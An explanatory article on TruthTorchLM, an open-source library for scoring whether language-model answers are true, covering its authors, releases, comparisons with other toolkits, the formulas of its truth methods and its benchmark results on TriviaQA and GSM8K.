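# TruthTorchLM: a Python library for predicting whether language-model answers are true

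## What TruthTorchLM is, who built it and who uses it

TruthTorchLM is an open-source Python library for predicting whether a large language model's answers are true. Duygu Nur Yaldiz, Yavuz Faruk Bakman and colleagues at the University of Southern California built it with co-authors at the US bank Capital One, and released it in 2025. By then researchers had proposed dozens of ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Some use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, some have the model answer the same question several times, and some search the web. The library offers more than 30 of these methods through one interface, so users can run several on the same answer and compare the results. It flags answers that are likely to be false and leaves users to decide what to do about them.

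### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

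p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, for example, give an answer with a probability of about 0.59.

This procedure doesn't look up facts. The probabilities measure how well a token continues the text, which is often a fair guide to truth but sometimes a bad one. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduces the library, includes a sample biography of the actor Andrew Shue in which Meta's model LLaMA-3-8B wrote that he played Andrew Clark in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*. The year is right and the film has a character of that name, but Emilio Estevez played the part.

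*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such errors can escape notice because a model may settle early on a wrong concept and then continue fluently, with little uncertainty from one token to the next. In the Shue biography, the likely point of error is the film's title. The year and the character's name are easy to predict after it, and a true sentence about Estevez could show similar token probabilities. Those probabilities alone can therefore miss the mistake, which is one reason to try other signals.

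The signals a user can use depend on their access to the model. Black-box access gives only the text. Grey-box access adds the token probabilities, and white-box access adds the internal activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. White-box methods can't be used with a commercial model behind an API (a service that takes a prompt and sends back text), and grey-box methods work only if the provider returns probabilities.

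Yaldiz and colleagues sort 18 of their methods by these levels. Ten need only the text, five need token probabilities and three need activations. Seven of the ten text-only, or black-box, methods also need further generations beyond the answer, each of which takes time or costs money.

The developers call any such scoring procedure a truth method and the number it returns a truth value. A higher truth value means the answer is more likely to be true, but the value is not necessarily a probability. Some methods return numbers between 0 and 1 and others return numbers from minus infinity to 0, so users need to calibrate the raw values (map them to a common scale) before comparing them across methods.

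### One call, from question to score

The core function of the library is `generate_with_truth_value`. The developers illustrate it with the question "What is the capital city of France?"

The caller passes in a chat history, which is a list of messages with a role attached to each. Here it holds a system message with general instructions, followed by the user's question. The caller also passes in a list of truth methods. The example has three:

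- Confidence, which works from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- LARS, a trained model that turns token probabilities into a score.
- SelfDetection, which puts reworded versions of the question to the model and checks whether the answers agree. The example sets the number of questions to five.

The user also passes the usual generation settings. The example uses a limit of 100 new tokens and a temperature of 0.7, which makes improbable tokens rarer than at the neutral setting of 1.

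The model then answers. If the caller supplies a model and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the library runs the model locally through HuggingFace, the most common framework for open models. If the caller supplies only a name, such as "gpt-4o", the library sends the messages to the provider through LiteLLM, which gives many commercial APIs a common format. The caller lists truth methods the same way in both cases, but a white-box method would fail with a model reached through an API.

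Scoring starts once the answer is complete and doesn't alter it. Every truth method has a `forward` function, which takes material from the generation, such as the token ids of the answer, the model and the tokenizer, and returns a truth value. Scoring can add a lot of computation, since SelfDetection needs the model to generate more text.

The caller receives the answer with three truth values and, on request, the details behind each. The output also contains a normalised version of every value, which a newcomer could easily mistake for the probability that the answer is right. The developers warn on the library's page on PyPI (the Python Package Index, from which most Python users install software) that this normalised value is meaningless before calibration. They also recommend the function mainly for short answers. A separate function splits longer texts into single claims and scores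 each one.

To add a method, a user writes a subclass of `TruthMethod`, a Python class that inherits the library's shared code and supplies its own `forward`. For example, someone who suspects that a model makes more mistakes in long answers could write a `forward` that returns the negative of the answer's token count. This would be a crude but valid truth method that gives shorter answers higher values. The user can list the new method alongside the built-in ones and pass it to the same evaluation and calibration functions. This may be the library's main attraction for a research group with a new idea, because the group writes the scoring rule and gets the baselines, datasets and metrics ready-made.

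### Authors, releases and licence

The paper has twelve authors. Six are at the University of Southern California, four are at Capital One, one is at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, and one is an independent researcher. According to a May 2025 announcement on the website of Sungmin Kang, one of the California authors, the library took a year to develop (*TruthTorchLM*, 2025). The group had earlier invented two of the library's methods, LARS and MARS, which is relevant when reading its rankings of the methods.

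The developers published the first version on PyPI on 7 January 2025 and 14 more by 5 February. Version 0.1.17 followed on 14 March. They then published no new version there for eleven months, during which the preprint and the conference paper appeared. On 20 February 2026 they released 0.1.18 and, 37 minutes later, 0.1.19, which was still the newest version in August 2026. This pattern is typical of research software, with most of the work done before the paper and occasional fixes after it. A company building on the library should expect to do some of the maintenance itself.

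The developers changed their description of the library early on. On PyPI, the title of version 0.1.2 describes it as a library for "Hallucination Detection" (hallucination is the field's word for false or invented output). Version 0.1.5, dated five days later, replaces that phrase with "Assessing Truthfulness". Both versions list the same 23 methods, so the change was in framing.

The description of version 0.1.19 gives the number of methods as "more than 30" but names only 25. Those 25 come from 18 papers because the developers count variants separately, and five come from a single paper on black-box uncertainty. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out ContextCheck. According to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Truthtorchlm* (2025), version 0.1.15 added that method along with MiniCheck, which is on the list. Both check an answer against a supplied context.

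The same notes list bug fixes to the cross-examination, verbalized confidence, P(True) and LARS methods between versions 0.1.13 and 0.1.15. Repeating an experiment from the first weeks of 2025 with a current version may therefore give different scores, which is a good reason to record the version number.

Yaldiz and colleagues posted the preprint of *TruthTorchLM* (2025) on 10 July 2025. They presented the final version that November in Suzhou, in the system demonstrations track of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. Both versions have the same benchmark results, but the final one adds advice on choosing a method. The advice is to rule out methods that need documents, labelled data, model access or computing time the user doesn't have, then test the rest on data from the task at hand.

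The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it on condition that they keep the copyright notice.

### How it compares with Guardrails, LM-Polygraph and UQLM

Yaldiz and colleagues compare TruthTorchLM with two older open-source projects, one of which is Guardrails. In their abstract, they say Guardrails focuses "solely" on checking answers against documents. In their related work section, they more carefully describe it as a toolkit for safe and structured outputs that works "primarily" through such checks. By the second description, Guardrails has a different purpose, keeping an application's output within set rules, and it competes with TruthTorchLM only where a rule concerns truth.

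LM-Polygraph is more similar to TruthTorchLM. It implements uncertainty estimation methods, which score an answer using only the model's own probabilities, activations or outputs. Yaldiz and colleagues state that it covers only these methods and lacks supervised methods (those trained on answers already labelled correct or incorrect), checks against documents, and tools such as web search.

If LM-Polygraph contains only uncertainty methods, then by definition it lacks document checks and web search, but it could still include supervised methods. LARS, for example, is a supervised method in TruthTorchLM, and it comes from a paper whose title describes it as a trainable scoring function for uncertainty estimation. Yaldiz and colleagues cite only the 2023 paper that introduced LM-Polygraph to support their description. It is safest to read their claim as describing LM-Polygraph as first published,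 and to check its current list of methods before choosing between it and TruthTorchLM.

TruthTorchLM and LM-Polygraph differ in at least one practical way, which is the model access they need to compute semantic entropy, a widely used measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) tested LM-Polygraph on two open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It reports that LM-Polygraph's version of semantic entropy was incompatible with GPT-4o-mini because the code needed direct access to the model's logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities). Yaldiz and colleagues report results for semantic entropy on the same model, since their version needs only output probabilities. This difference concerns one method at one point in time, but it would matter to someone who works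 only with commercial models.

The third toolkit, UQLM, appeared two days before the TruthTorchLM preprint. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) present it in *UQLM* as a Python package for detecting hallucinations with uncertainty methods. All of its scorers return a confidence between 0 and 1 for the whole response, so users don't have to interpret mixed scales as they do with TruthTorchLM's raw values, though the confidence may still be a poor estimate of the chance that the response is right. The TruthTorchLM preprint understandably does not discuss UQLM, but neither does the conference version from four months later, so its comparison omits a direct competitor.

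Yaldiz and colleagues compared the contents of the toolkits but did not run them side by side, so they offer no evidence that TruthTorchLM is faster, more accurate or easier to use. They make a good case for the library based on its breadth. A user can try a web search, a trained classifier and an uncertainty score on the same answers in one call. That case is much weaker for someone who needs only uncertainty scores, who could also reasonably choose LM-Polygraph or UQLM.

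### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that anyone outside the group has run TruthTorchLM. The clearest published case of use is a 2025 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which compares several methods and names the library as the software used. The survey was probably not written by outsiders, because its description of the experiment matches that of Yaldiz and colleagues almost word for word. Both use the same three datasets, the same sample of 1,000 questions from each of the two short-answer sets and the same two models.

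Citations are weaker evidence of use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025), a paper on models that look up documents as they reason, cites the TruthTorchLM preprint. This shows that its authors knew of the library but not that they installed it, since researchers often cite a toolkit to acknowledge related work. There is firmer evidence of use for LM-Polygraph, as the experiments with GPT-4o-mini show.

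Capital One took part in the project, but in presenting the work it has not said that it uses the library on its own systems. Its *TruthTorchLM* page lists the paper among the bank's research publications and gives the abstract, without mentioning a product or an internal deployment. The bank could be using the library without saying so, because the MIT licence does not require companies to disclose what they run. Downloads and activity in the GitHub repository would be a better measure of the library's reach, but both are unknown.

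## How the truth methods compute their scores

The conference paper *TruthTorchLM* classifies the library's methods by whether they check the answer against documents, whether they are supervised, how much access to the model they need, and whether they are sampling-based, meaning that they have the model answer several times. The table below classifies the paper's 18 methods by all four criteria. In it, "documents" marks methods that need outside text, and "trained" marks supervised methods.

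| Access | Works from the one answer | Needs further generations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | VerbalizedConfidence, GoogleSearchCheck (documents), MiniCheck (documents) | SelfDetection, MatrixDegree, Eccentricity, KernelLanguageEntropy, DirectionalEntailmentGraph, CrossExamination, MultiLLMCollab |
| Token probabilities (grey-box) | MARS, PTrue, LARS (trained) | SemanticEntropy, SAR |
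| Activations (white-box) | AttentionScore, SAPLMA (trained) | Inside |

The PyPI page lists 25 methods, omitting SAR and ContextCheck. Adding those two makes 27, and neither the PyPI page nor the paper lists the rest of the advertised "more than 30".

The library paper gives no formulas. Most of the formulas below come from *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025), a separate study by the same California group. Its appendix describes how the group implemented 19 of the methods. The study's code is in its own repository, so the library may differ in some details.

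### Token probabilities

Confidence is the simplest method. The developers credit it to the same paper from which Bakman and colleagues take length-normalised scoring, which is the mean log-probability of the answer's L tokens:

score = (1/L) × [log p(t₁ | question) + … + log p(t_L | question, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)]

Averaging the log-probabilities stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a joint probability of 0.35 and a five-token answer has one of 0.59, but both have a mean log-probability of −0.105.

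A plain mean also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a model answers "The capital is Lyon", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the first three words and 0.4 for the city. The mean log-probability corresponds to a token probability of 0.77, which looks fairly safe, although the city is the only word that answers the question and has a probability of only 0.4.

MARS and tokenSAR replace the equal weights with weights for importance:

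score = w₁ × log p(t₁ | question) + … + w_L × log p(t_L | question, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)

With illustrative weights of 0.1 on each of the first three words and 0.7 on "Lyon", the typical probability falls to 0.52. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, MARS gives more weight to tokens that help to answer the question, while tokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that carry much of the meaning. In "Paris, a city on the Seine", tokenSAR could therefore give "Seine" more weight than MARS does.

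*LUMOS* (2026), a paper that uses MARS to study how training data shapes a model's answers, describes how MARS computes its weights. MARS removes parts of the response and measures the effect on its meaning. It does this with a small model, based on the language model BERT, that takes a question, a reference answer and a response and predicts whether the response is correct. A new answer has no reference, so the complete response presumably serves as the reference when the small model assesses the shortened one.

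*MARS* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, presents it as a replacement for length-normalised scoring inside other probability-based methods, including the entropy methods below. The paper lists two limitations: the weights come from existing models and might improve with human labels for importance, and the tests covered only English questions with objectively correct answers.

The Entropy method samples several answers from the model, computes the length-normalised score of each, and takes the negative of their average. The result is high when the model gives low probabilities to its answers. However, it can also be high when the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

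Semantic Entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. An entailment model, a small model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers in both directions. Two answers go into the same cluster if entailment scores higher than contradiction each way. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" The answers "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" form one cluster, and "Corinth" forms another.

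The probability of a cluster, P(c), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. There are two published ways to turn these numbers into a score. Lin and colleagues describe the usual entropy formula:

−Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Bakman and colleagues instead average −ln P(c) over the clusters, so a rare meaning has the same weight as a common one. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the usual formula gives 0.50 and the average gives 0.92. Two programs could therefore report different semantic entropies for identical samples, which makes it risky to use one program's cut-off with the other.

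The library also includes NumSemanticSetUncertainty, which counts the clusters and needs no probabilities. SentSAR uses graded similarity instead of hard clusters, so an answer gets support from others close to it in meaning. SAR combines sentSAR with the token weights of tokenSAR.

Unlike these hand-written rules, LARS is a supervised method that learns its rule from labelled answers. It is a small encoder-only transformer, a network that processes a whole text at once. It takes the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities as input, and outputs a score. Since this kind of transformer works on tokens, LARS first sorts each probability into one of a fixed set of ranges, which it can then treat much like a token. In principle, it can learn that a low probability matters more on a surname than on "the".

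### Agreement among repeated answers

A user who sees only a model's text can still ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Suppose the user asks for the capital of France five times, and the model answers "Paris" four times and "Lyon" once.

The most direct measure is the entropy of the cluster shares, which are 4/5 and 1/5:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

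SelfDetection uses this formula but varies the wording of the question. It has the model paraphrase the question five times, showing it the earlier paraphrases so that each new one differs, and then answer each version. This takes about ten extra generations, compared with five for plain resampling.

Several other methods start from a similarity matrix, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. Lin and colleagues tried three ways to fill it. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in both. It takes little compute, but it ignores word order and can give a high score to two answers that differ only by a "not". The other two use an entailment model and take either the probability that one answer follows from the other or the probability that the two don't contradict each other.

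Lin and colleagues got the best results with entailment, and one of their examples suggests why. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty even though most of the answers were poor. The entailment-based score indicated high uncertainty because few of the answers followed from one another.

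For the five answers about France, let the similarity be 1 between answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise. With "Lyon" last, the matrix W is:

```
1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 1
```

The degree of an answer is the sum of its row, so each "Paris" has a degree of 4 and "Lyon" has a degree of 1. Degree-matrix uncertainty is the missing share of the maximum possible similarity. The maximum total for five answers is 25, and these total 17, so the uncertainty is (25 − 17)/25 = 0.32.

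The eigenvalue sum treats the answers as points in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. It uses the graph's normalised Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) × W × D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix and D holds the degrees on its diagonal. If answers are either fully linked or not linked at all, the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate groups. The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ, so each zero eigenvalue adds 1. In the example the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 2, the number of clusters.

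Unlike plain counting, the score also works when answers are only partly similar, such as "Olympia" and "Greece". Among the real questions in *Generating with Confidence*, ten answers about the rock group of two Pink Floyd members scored slightly above 2, and ten about the singer Kathleen Ferrier's cause of death scored almost 6.

Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their average position, using the eigenvectors of the same Laplacian as coordinates. These coordinates put similar answers close together. With two eigenvectors, each "Paris" is at (0.5, 0), "Lyon" is at (0, 1) and the average is at (0.4, 0.2). Each "Paris" is 0.22 from the average, and "Lyon" is 0.89 from it. The eccentricity of the set is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1 in this example.

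KernelLanguageEntropy starts from a simpler Laplacian, L = D − W, and computes the heat kernel e^(−tL), which describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t. The method then scales the kernel so that its eigenvalues add up to 1 and takes their entropy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that many separate clusters produce several large eigenvalues and a high entropy, while a fully connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and a low entropy. In the example, the entropy is 0.71 at t = 1 and approaches 0.50, the entropy of the cluster shares, as t grows.

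The next table compares the example with the cases of full agreement and full disagreement. Eccentricity here uses one eigenvector per cluster, and kernel entropy uses t = 1.

| Uncertainty score | Five times "Paris" | Four "Paris", one "Lyon" | Five different cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of cluster shares | 0 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Degree matrix | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Eccentricity | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
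| Eigenvalue sum | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.61 |

All five scores rise with disagreement, so they need a change of sign to serve as truth values.

These scores also describe the question rather than any particular answer. If the model returned "Lyon" to the user, the degree-matrix uncertainty would still be 0.32. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in one answer. Degree-matrix confidence is an answer's degree divided by the number of answers, so it is 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Lyon". Eccentricity confidence is the negative of an answer's distance from the average, which is −0.22 for "Paris" and −0.89 for "Lyon". The library has uncertainty and confidence versions of both methods, and the confidence version is the more natural choice for deciding whether to show a given answer.

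DirectionalEntailmentGraph accounts for the direction of entailment. Its source paper, *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024), points out that earlier methods mostly rely on symmetric similarity. But entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues average the two directions and so lose this information, which a directed graph can keep.

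The sampling-based methods share a more serious failure, which is that they use only the agreement among the answers. If the model answered "Lyon" all five times, every score would be the same as if it had answered "Paris" five times. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss errors a model learned from its training data, or cases where it is overconfident. The measures are also uninformative at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and repeats the same answer. Paraphrasing the question can still vary the answers at that setting, but a model that has learned a wrong fact may well repeat it however the question is worded.

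### Internal activations

White-box methods check the model's internals for signs of error. SAPLMA is a small neural network that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations at its last token. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and needs labelled examples for training. It could in principle catch an error that the model repeats, if the activations for false answers differ from those for true ones.

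Bakman and colleagues changed SAPLMA in two ways. They put the question in front of the answer, which improved the results in their tests. They also used the activations of the last layer instead of the 28th, which the original paper recommends for most models, because they found no significant difference among the late layers.

Inside, a method from the paper *INSIDE*, compares the activations of five answers to the same question. Bakman and colleagues take each answer's middle-layer activations at the last token, build a five-by-five covariance matrix from them, add 0.001 to its diagonal, and average the logarithms of its eigenvalues. This average is the uncertainty score. If the five sets of activations are identical, four of the eigenvalues are 0.001, whose logarithm is about −6.9, so the score is low. If the activations point in different directions, more of the eigenvalues are large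 and the score is higher. The method therefore measures spread in meaning without an entailment model, but it would still give five identical wrong answers a low uncertainty score.

The original INSIDE method also includes feature clipping, which alters the model's activations during generation. Bakman and colleagues left it out. The library paper doesn't specify whether the library also omits clipping, or whether its SAPLMA uses the last layer and includes the question. Anyone reproducing the original papers would need to check these points in the code, since a result for "Inside" may not include clipping.

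AttentionScore needs no samples or training. It uses attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, and on the current one, as it processes a text. The weights form a triangular matrix because a token can't draw on later tokens. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the method can compute the log-determinant quickly by adding the logarithms of those entries, which show how much attention each token gives to itself. Bakman and colleagues used the 23rd layer for LLaMA-3-8B, following the original paper's recommendation. A user with a different model would first have to find a suitable layer.

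### Asking a model for a verdict

PTrue asks the model whether its answer is true. In the version by Bakman and colleagues, the prompt contains the question, several sampled answers presented as "brainstormed ideas", and the answer under review. The model has to say whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "true".

The group's library paper lists PTrue as grey-box, while the group's survey lists it as black-box. Grey-box fits better, because the score is a token probability. Lin and colleagues note that a user without access to probabilities could sample many verdicts instead, though this takes considerable computation. The library paper also lists PTrue as needing no sampling, but it does need extra answers if the library uses the prompt with brainstormed ideas.

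VerbalizedConfidence needs only text. The model receives the question and its answer and has to reply with a single number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (maximum confidence). This takes one short call. The scale is coarse, and many answers are likely to get the same number, which makes it hard to set a precise cut-off.

In the original design of CrossExamination, an examiner model generates follow-up questions for the model that made a claim, then checks whether the answers are consistent with the claim. The examiner can be a second copy of the same model. This may expose an invented detail that the model can't support with other facts, but a model that gives consistent false answers could still pass.

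MultiLLMCollab uses other models to review or challenge the answer. They may have information the first model lacks, so they are more likely to catch an error that it repeats every time. The benefit is smaller if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

### Checking against outside evidence

GoogleSearchCheck and MiniCheck go beyond what any model remembers.

GoogleSearchCheck follows FacTool, a 2023 fact-checking system in which a language model writes search queries for a claim and compares the claim with the results. For the answer "Lyon", a search would return pages naming Paris as the capital, however often the model had repeated its mistake. The check can still fail if the queries are poor, the results are wrong, or the model that reads them misjudges them.

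MiniCheck uses a comparatively small model, built for this purpose, to compare an answer with a document the user already has. This suits an application that answers questions from a company's own files, which a web search would not find. The score measures whether the document supports the answer, so an answer copied from an outdated file can score well and still be false.

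## How the library tests its methods, and the results on short answers

A truth method is useful only if it tends to give correct answers higher values than incorrect ones. The library's `evaluate_truth_method` function tests this. The user passes in a dataset, a model, the truth methods to compare, the metrics and a correctness evaluator, which decides whether each answer is right. The code example in *TruthTorchLM* uses 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers, and limits each answer to 64 new tokens. Users can also supply their own dataset.

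The model answers each question, and every truth method gives the answer a truth value. The evaluator compares the answer with the reference and labels it 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The function computes the metrics from these truth values and labels.

### Deciding which answers are correct

One of the library's two kinds of evaluator, which includes exact match, ROUGE and BLEU, compares the wording of an answer with the reference. Exact match accepts only an identical string. ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words or word sequences the two texts share, so the user has to choose the score at which an answer counts as correct.

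Comparing the wording of answers can make a wrong answer look correct and a correct one look wrong. One TriviaQA question asks under which monarch David Lloyd George was Prime Minister, and the reference answer is "King George V". ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words two texts have in common, gives the wrong answer "King George VI" a score of 0.67 and the correct answer "It was during the reign of George V" a score of 0.36. A cut-off of 0.5, which several published studies use, would mislabel both.

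The other kind of evaluator is a language model acting as judge. It receives the question, the answer and the reference, and returns 0 or 1. Yaldiz and colleagues used a judge for their short-answer results. They don't name the model when describing the experiments, but their code example uses GPT-4o-mini, which Bakman and colleagues also used in the companion study.

### AUROC and PRR

The library can report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but these depend on the cut-off score chosen for each truth method. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore rely on two metrics that depend only on the order of the scores.

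AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a truth method gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. These form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

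The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a user gains by discarding low-scored answers. It is calculated from precision, which here means the share of kept answers that are correct. The next table shows the precision at each number of kept answers for the same example, along with the precision of a perfect ranking and the average precision of a random one.

| Answers kept | This method | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
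|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

PRR is the method's gain over random as a share of the largest possible gain:

PRR = (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) ≈ 0.75

PRR can be negative, because a ranking can be worse than random, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. If the method in the example ranked the five answers in the opposite order, the average precision would be 0.39 and PRR would be −0.79. On real data, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports a PRR of −0.05 for semantic entropy on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, but the margin is 0.14, so the result is hard to tell from zero.

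Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different PRRs, because an incorrect answer near the top lowers the precision at almost every level. For example, with three correct (C) and two incorrect (I) answers ordered from highest score to lowest, the rankings C C I I C and C I C C I both have an AUROC of 0.67, but PRR is 0.57 for the first and 0.38 for the second. PRR is the better metric for someone who plans to show users only the highest-scored answers.

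### How a judge's errors change the results

Both metrics treat the labels as true. If the judge makes mistakes at random, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that are really incorrect, and b the share of answers marked incorrect that are really correct. If these errors have nothing to do with the truth values, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

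If a and b were both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.86 would be measured as 0.79, and one of 0.60 as 0.58. The methods would rank in the same order, but the best method's AUROC would fall the most.

Errors that correlate with the truth values are worse, because they can change how the methods rank. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows this for answer length. ROUGE-L tends to favour short answers, and so does any method that multiplies token probabilities, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. When the paper tested length itself as a score, it did well with labels from word-overlap metrics but came last with labels from language models. The model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, which supports the library's choice of a model as judge.

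Santilli and colleagues also warn that using the same model to judge answers and as part of a scoring method could inflate that method's results. This may apply to the GPT-4o-mini results for VerbalizedConfidence and PTrue, where the model rates its own answers. The judge has the reference answer, which should limit the effect.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison between methods. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared human and automatic labels for seven scoring methods, using 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, verbalized confidence did best under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average under the better automatic judges. Semantic entropy, which ranked fourth with 0.76, fell by only 0.03. By the formula above, random errors that lowered the first method's AUROC by 0.11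 would have lowered the second's by about 0.07, so the errors were probably not random.

Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 61 papers that used automatic labels and found that only 14 had checked them against human judgement. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report such a check. Marking even 100 answers by hand would be a sensible first step for anyone using the library on a new task.

### Results on TriviaQA and GSM8K

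Yaldiz and colleagues tested 16 methods on 1,000 random questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They used LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The table below gives the methods' AUROC figures. Most of the gaps for GPT-4o-mini are for white-box methods, which can't run on it, and GoogleSearchCheck has results only for TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, LLaMA | GSM8K, GPT |
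|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | – | 0.815 | – |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.703 | 0.754 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| SemanticEntropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| KernelLanguageEntropy | 0.792 | 0.820 | 0.662 | 0.706 |
| SelfDetection | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.556 | 0.736 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.730 | 0.735 |
| VerbalizedConfidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
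| DirectionalEntailmentGraph | 0.745 | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| PTrue | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 |
| Inside | 0.711 | – | 0.689 | – |
| GoogleSearchCheck | 0.672 | 0.779 | – | – |
| CrossExamination | 0.664 | 0.718 | 0.585 | 0.768 |
| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.933 |
| AttentionScore | 0.523 | – | 0.503 | – |

The two supervised methods, LARS and SAPLMA, lead wherever they have results, except on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini. MultiLLMCollab scores 0.933 there, the highest figure in the table, but is second to last on TriviaQA with LLaMA. This may be because a second model can often solve a school maths problem itself but can't work out a trivia fact it never learned.

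Several other methods also depend heavily on the task. With LLaMA, SelfDetection falls from 0.780 on TriviaQA to 0.556 on GSM8K, and its PRR from 0.590 to 0.090. Rewording a maths problem may lead a weak model to solve it differently, so disagreement would be weak evidence about the original answer. AttentionScore is near chance on both datasets, with a slightly negative PRR (−0.024) on GSM8K.

Although GoogleSearchCheck uses web searches, it ranks 13th of 16 methods on TriviaQA with LLaMA, behind methods that use no outside evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, it ranks ninth of 13 by AUROC but ties for fourth by PRR, so its highest-scored answers were more reliable than its AUROC suggests.

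The paper's results table has no error bars, and many of the differences between methods are small. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, an AUROC near 0.80 has a 95% margin of roughly 0.03 either way. The margin grows when there are few correct or few incorrect answers. If GPT-4o-mini got only 60 of the maths problems wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of about 0.05. MultiLLMCollab's lead on GSM8K is probably real, but the order of Eccentricity, SAR, SemanticEntropy and KernelLanguageEntropy on TriviaQA with LLaMA could easily be due to chance.

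Yaldiz and colleagues call SAR the best unsupervised method for LLaMA on both datasets, but it leads by both metrics only on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, SAR leads by PRR (0.679 against 0.645 for Eccentricity), while Eccentricity leads by AUROC (0.809 against 0.804). The AUROC gap is too small to matter, so it would be fairer to call the two about equal on TriviaQA.

The paper doesn't report how much computation each method needs, which could change a user's choice. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, VerbalizedConfidence matches SAR, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.835, and needs much less computation because SAR requires several sampled answers. On GSM8K, however, VerbalizedConfidence has the lowest AUROC of the 12 methods tested with GPT-4o-mini.

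### Why LARS and SAPLMA may do worse elsewhere

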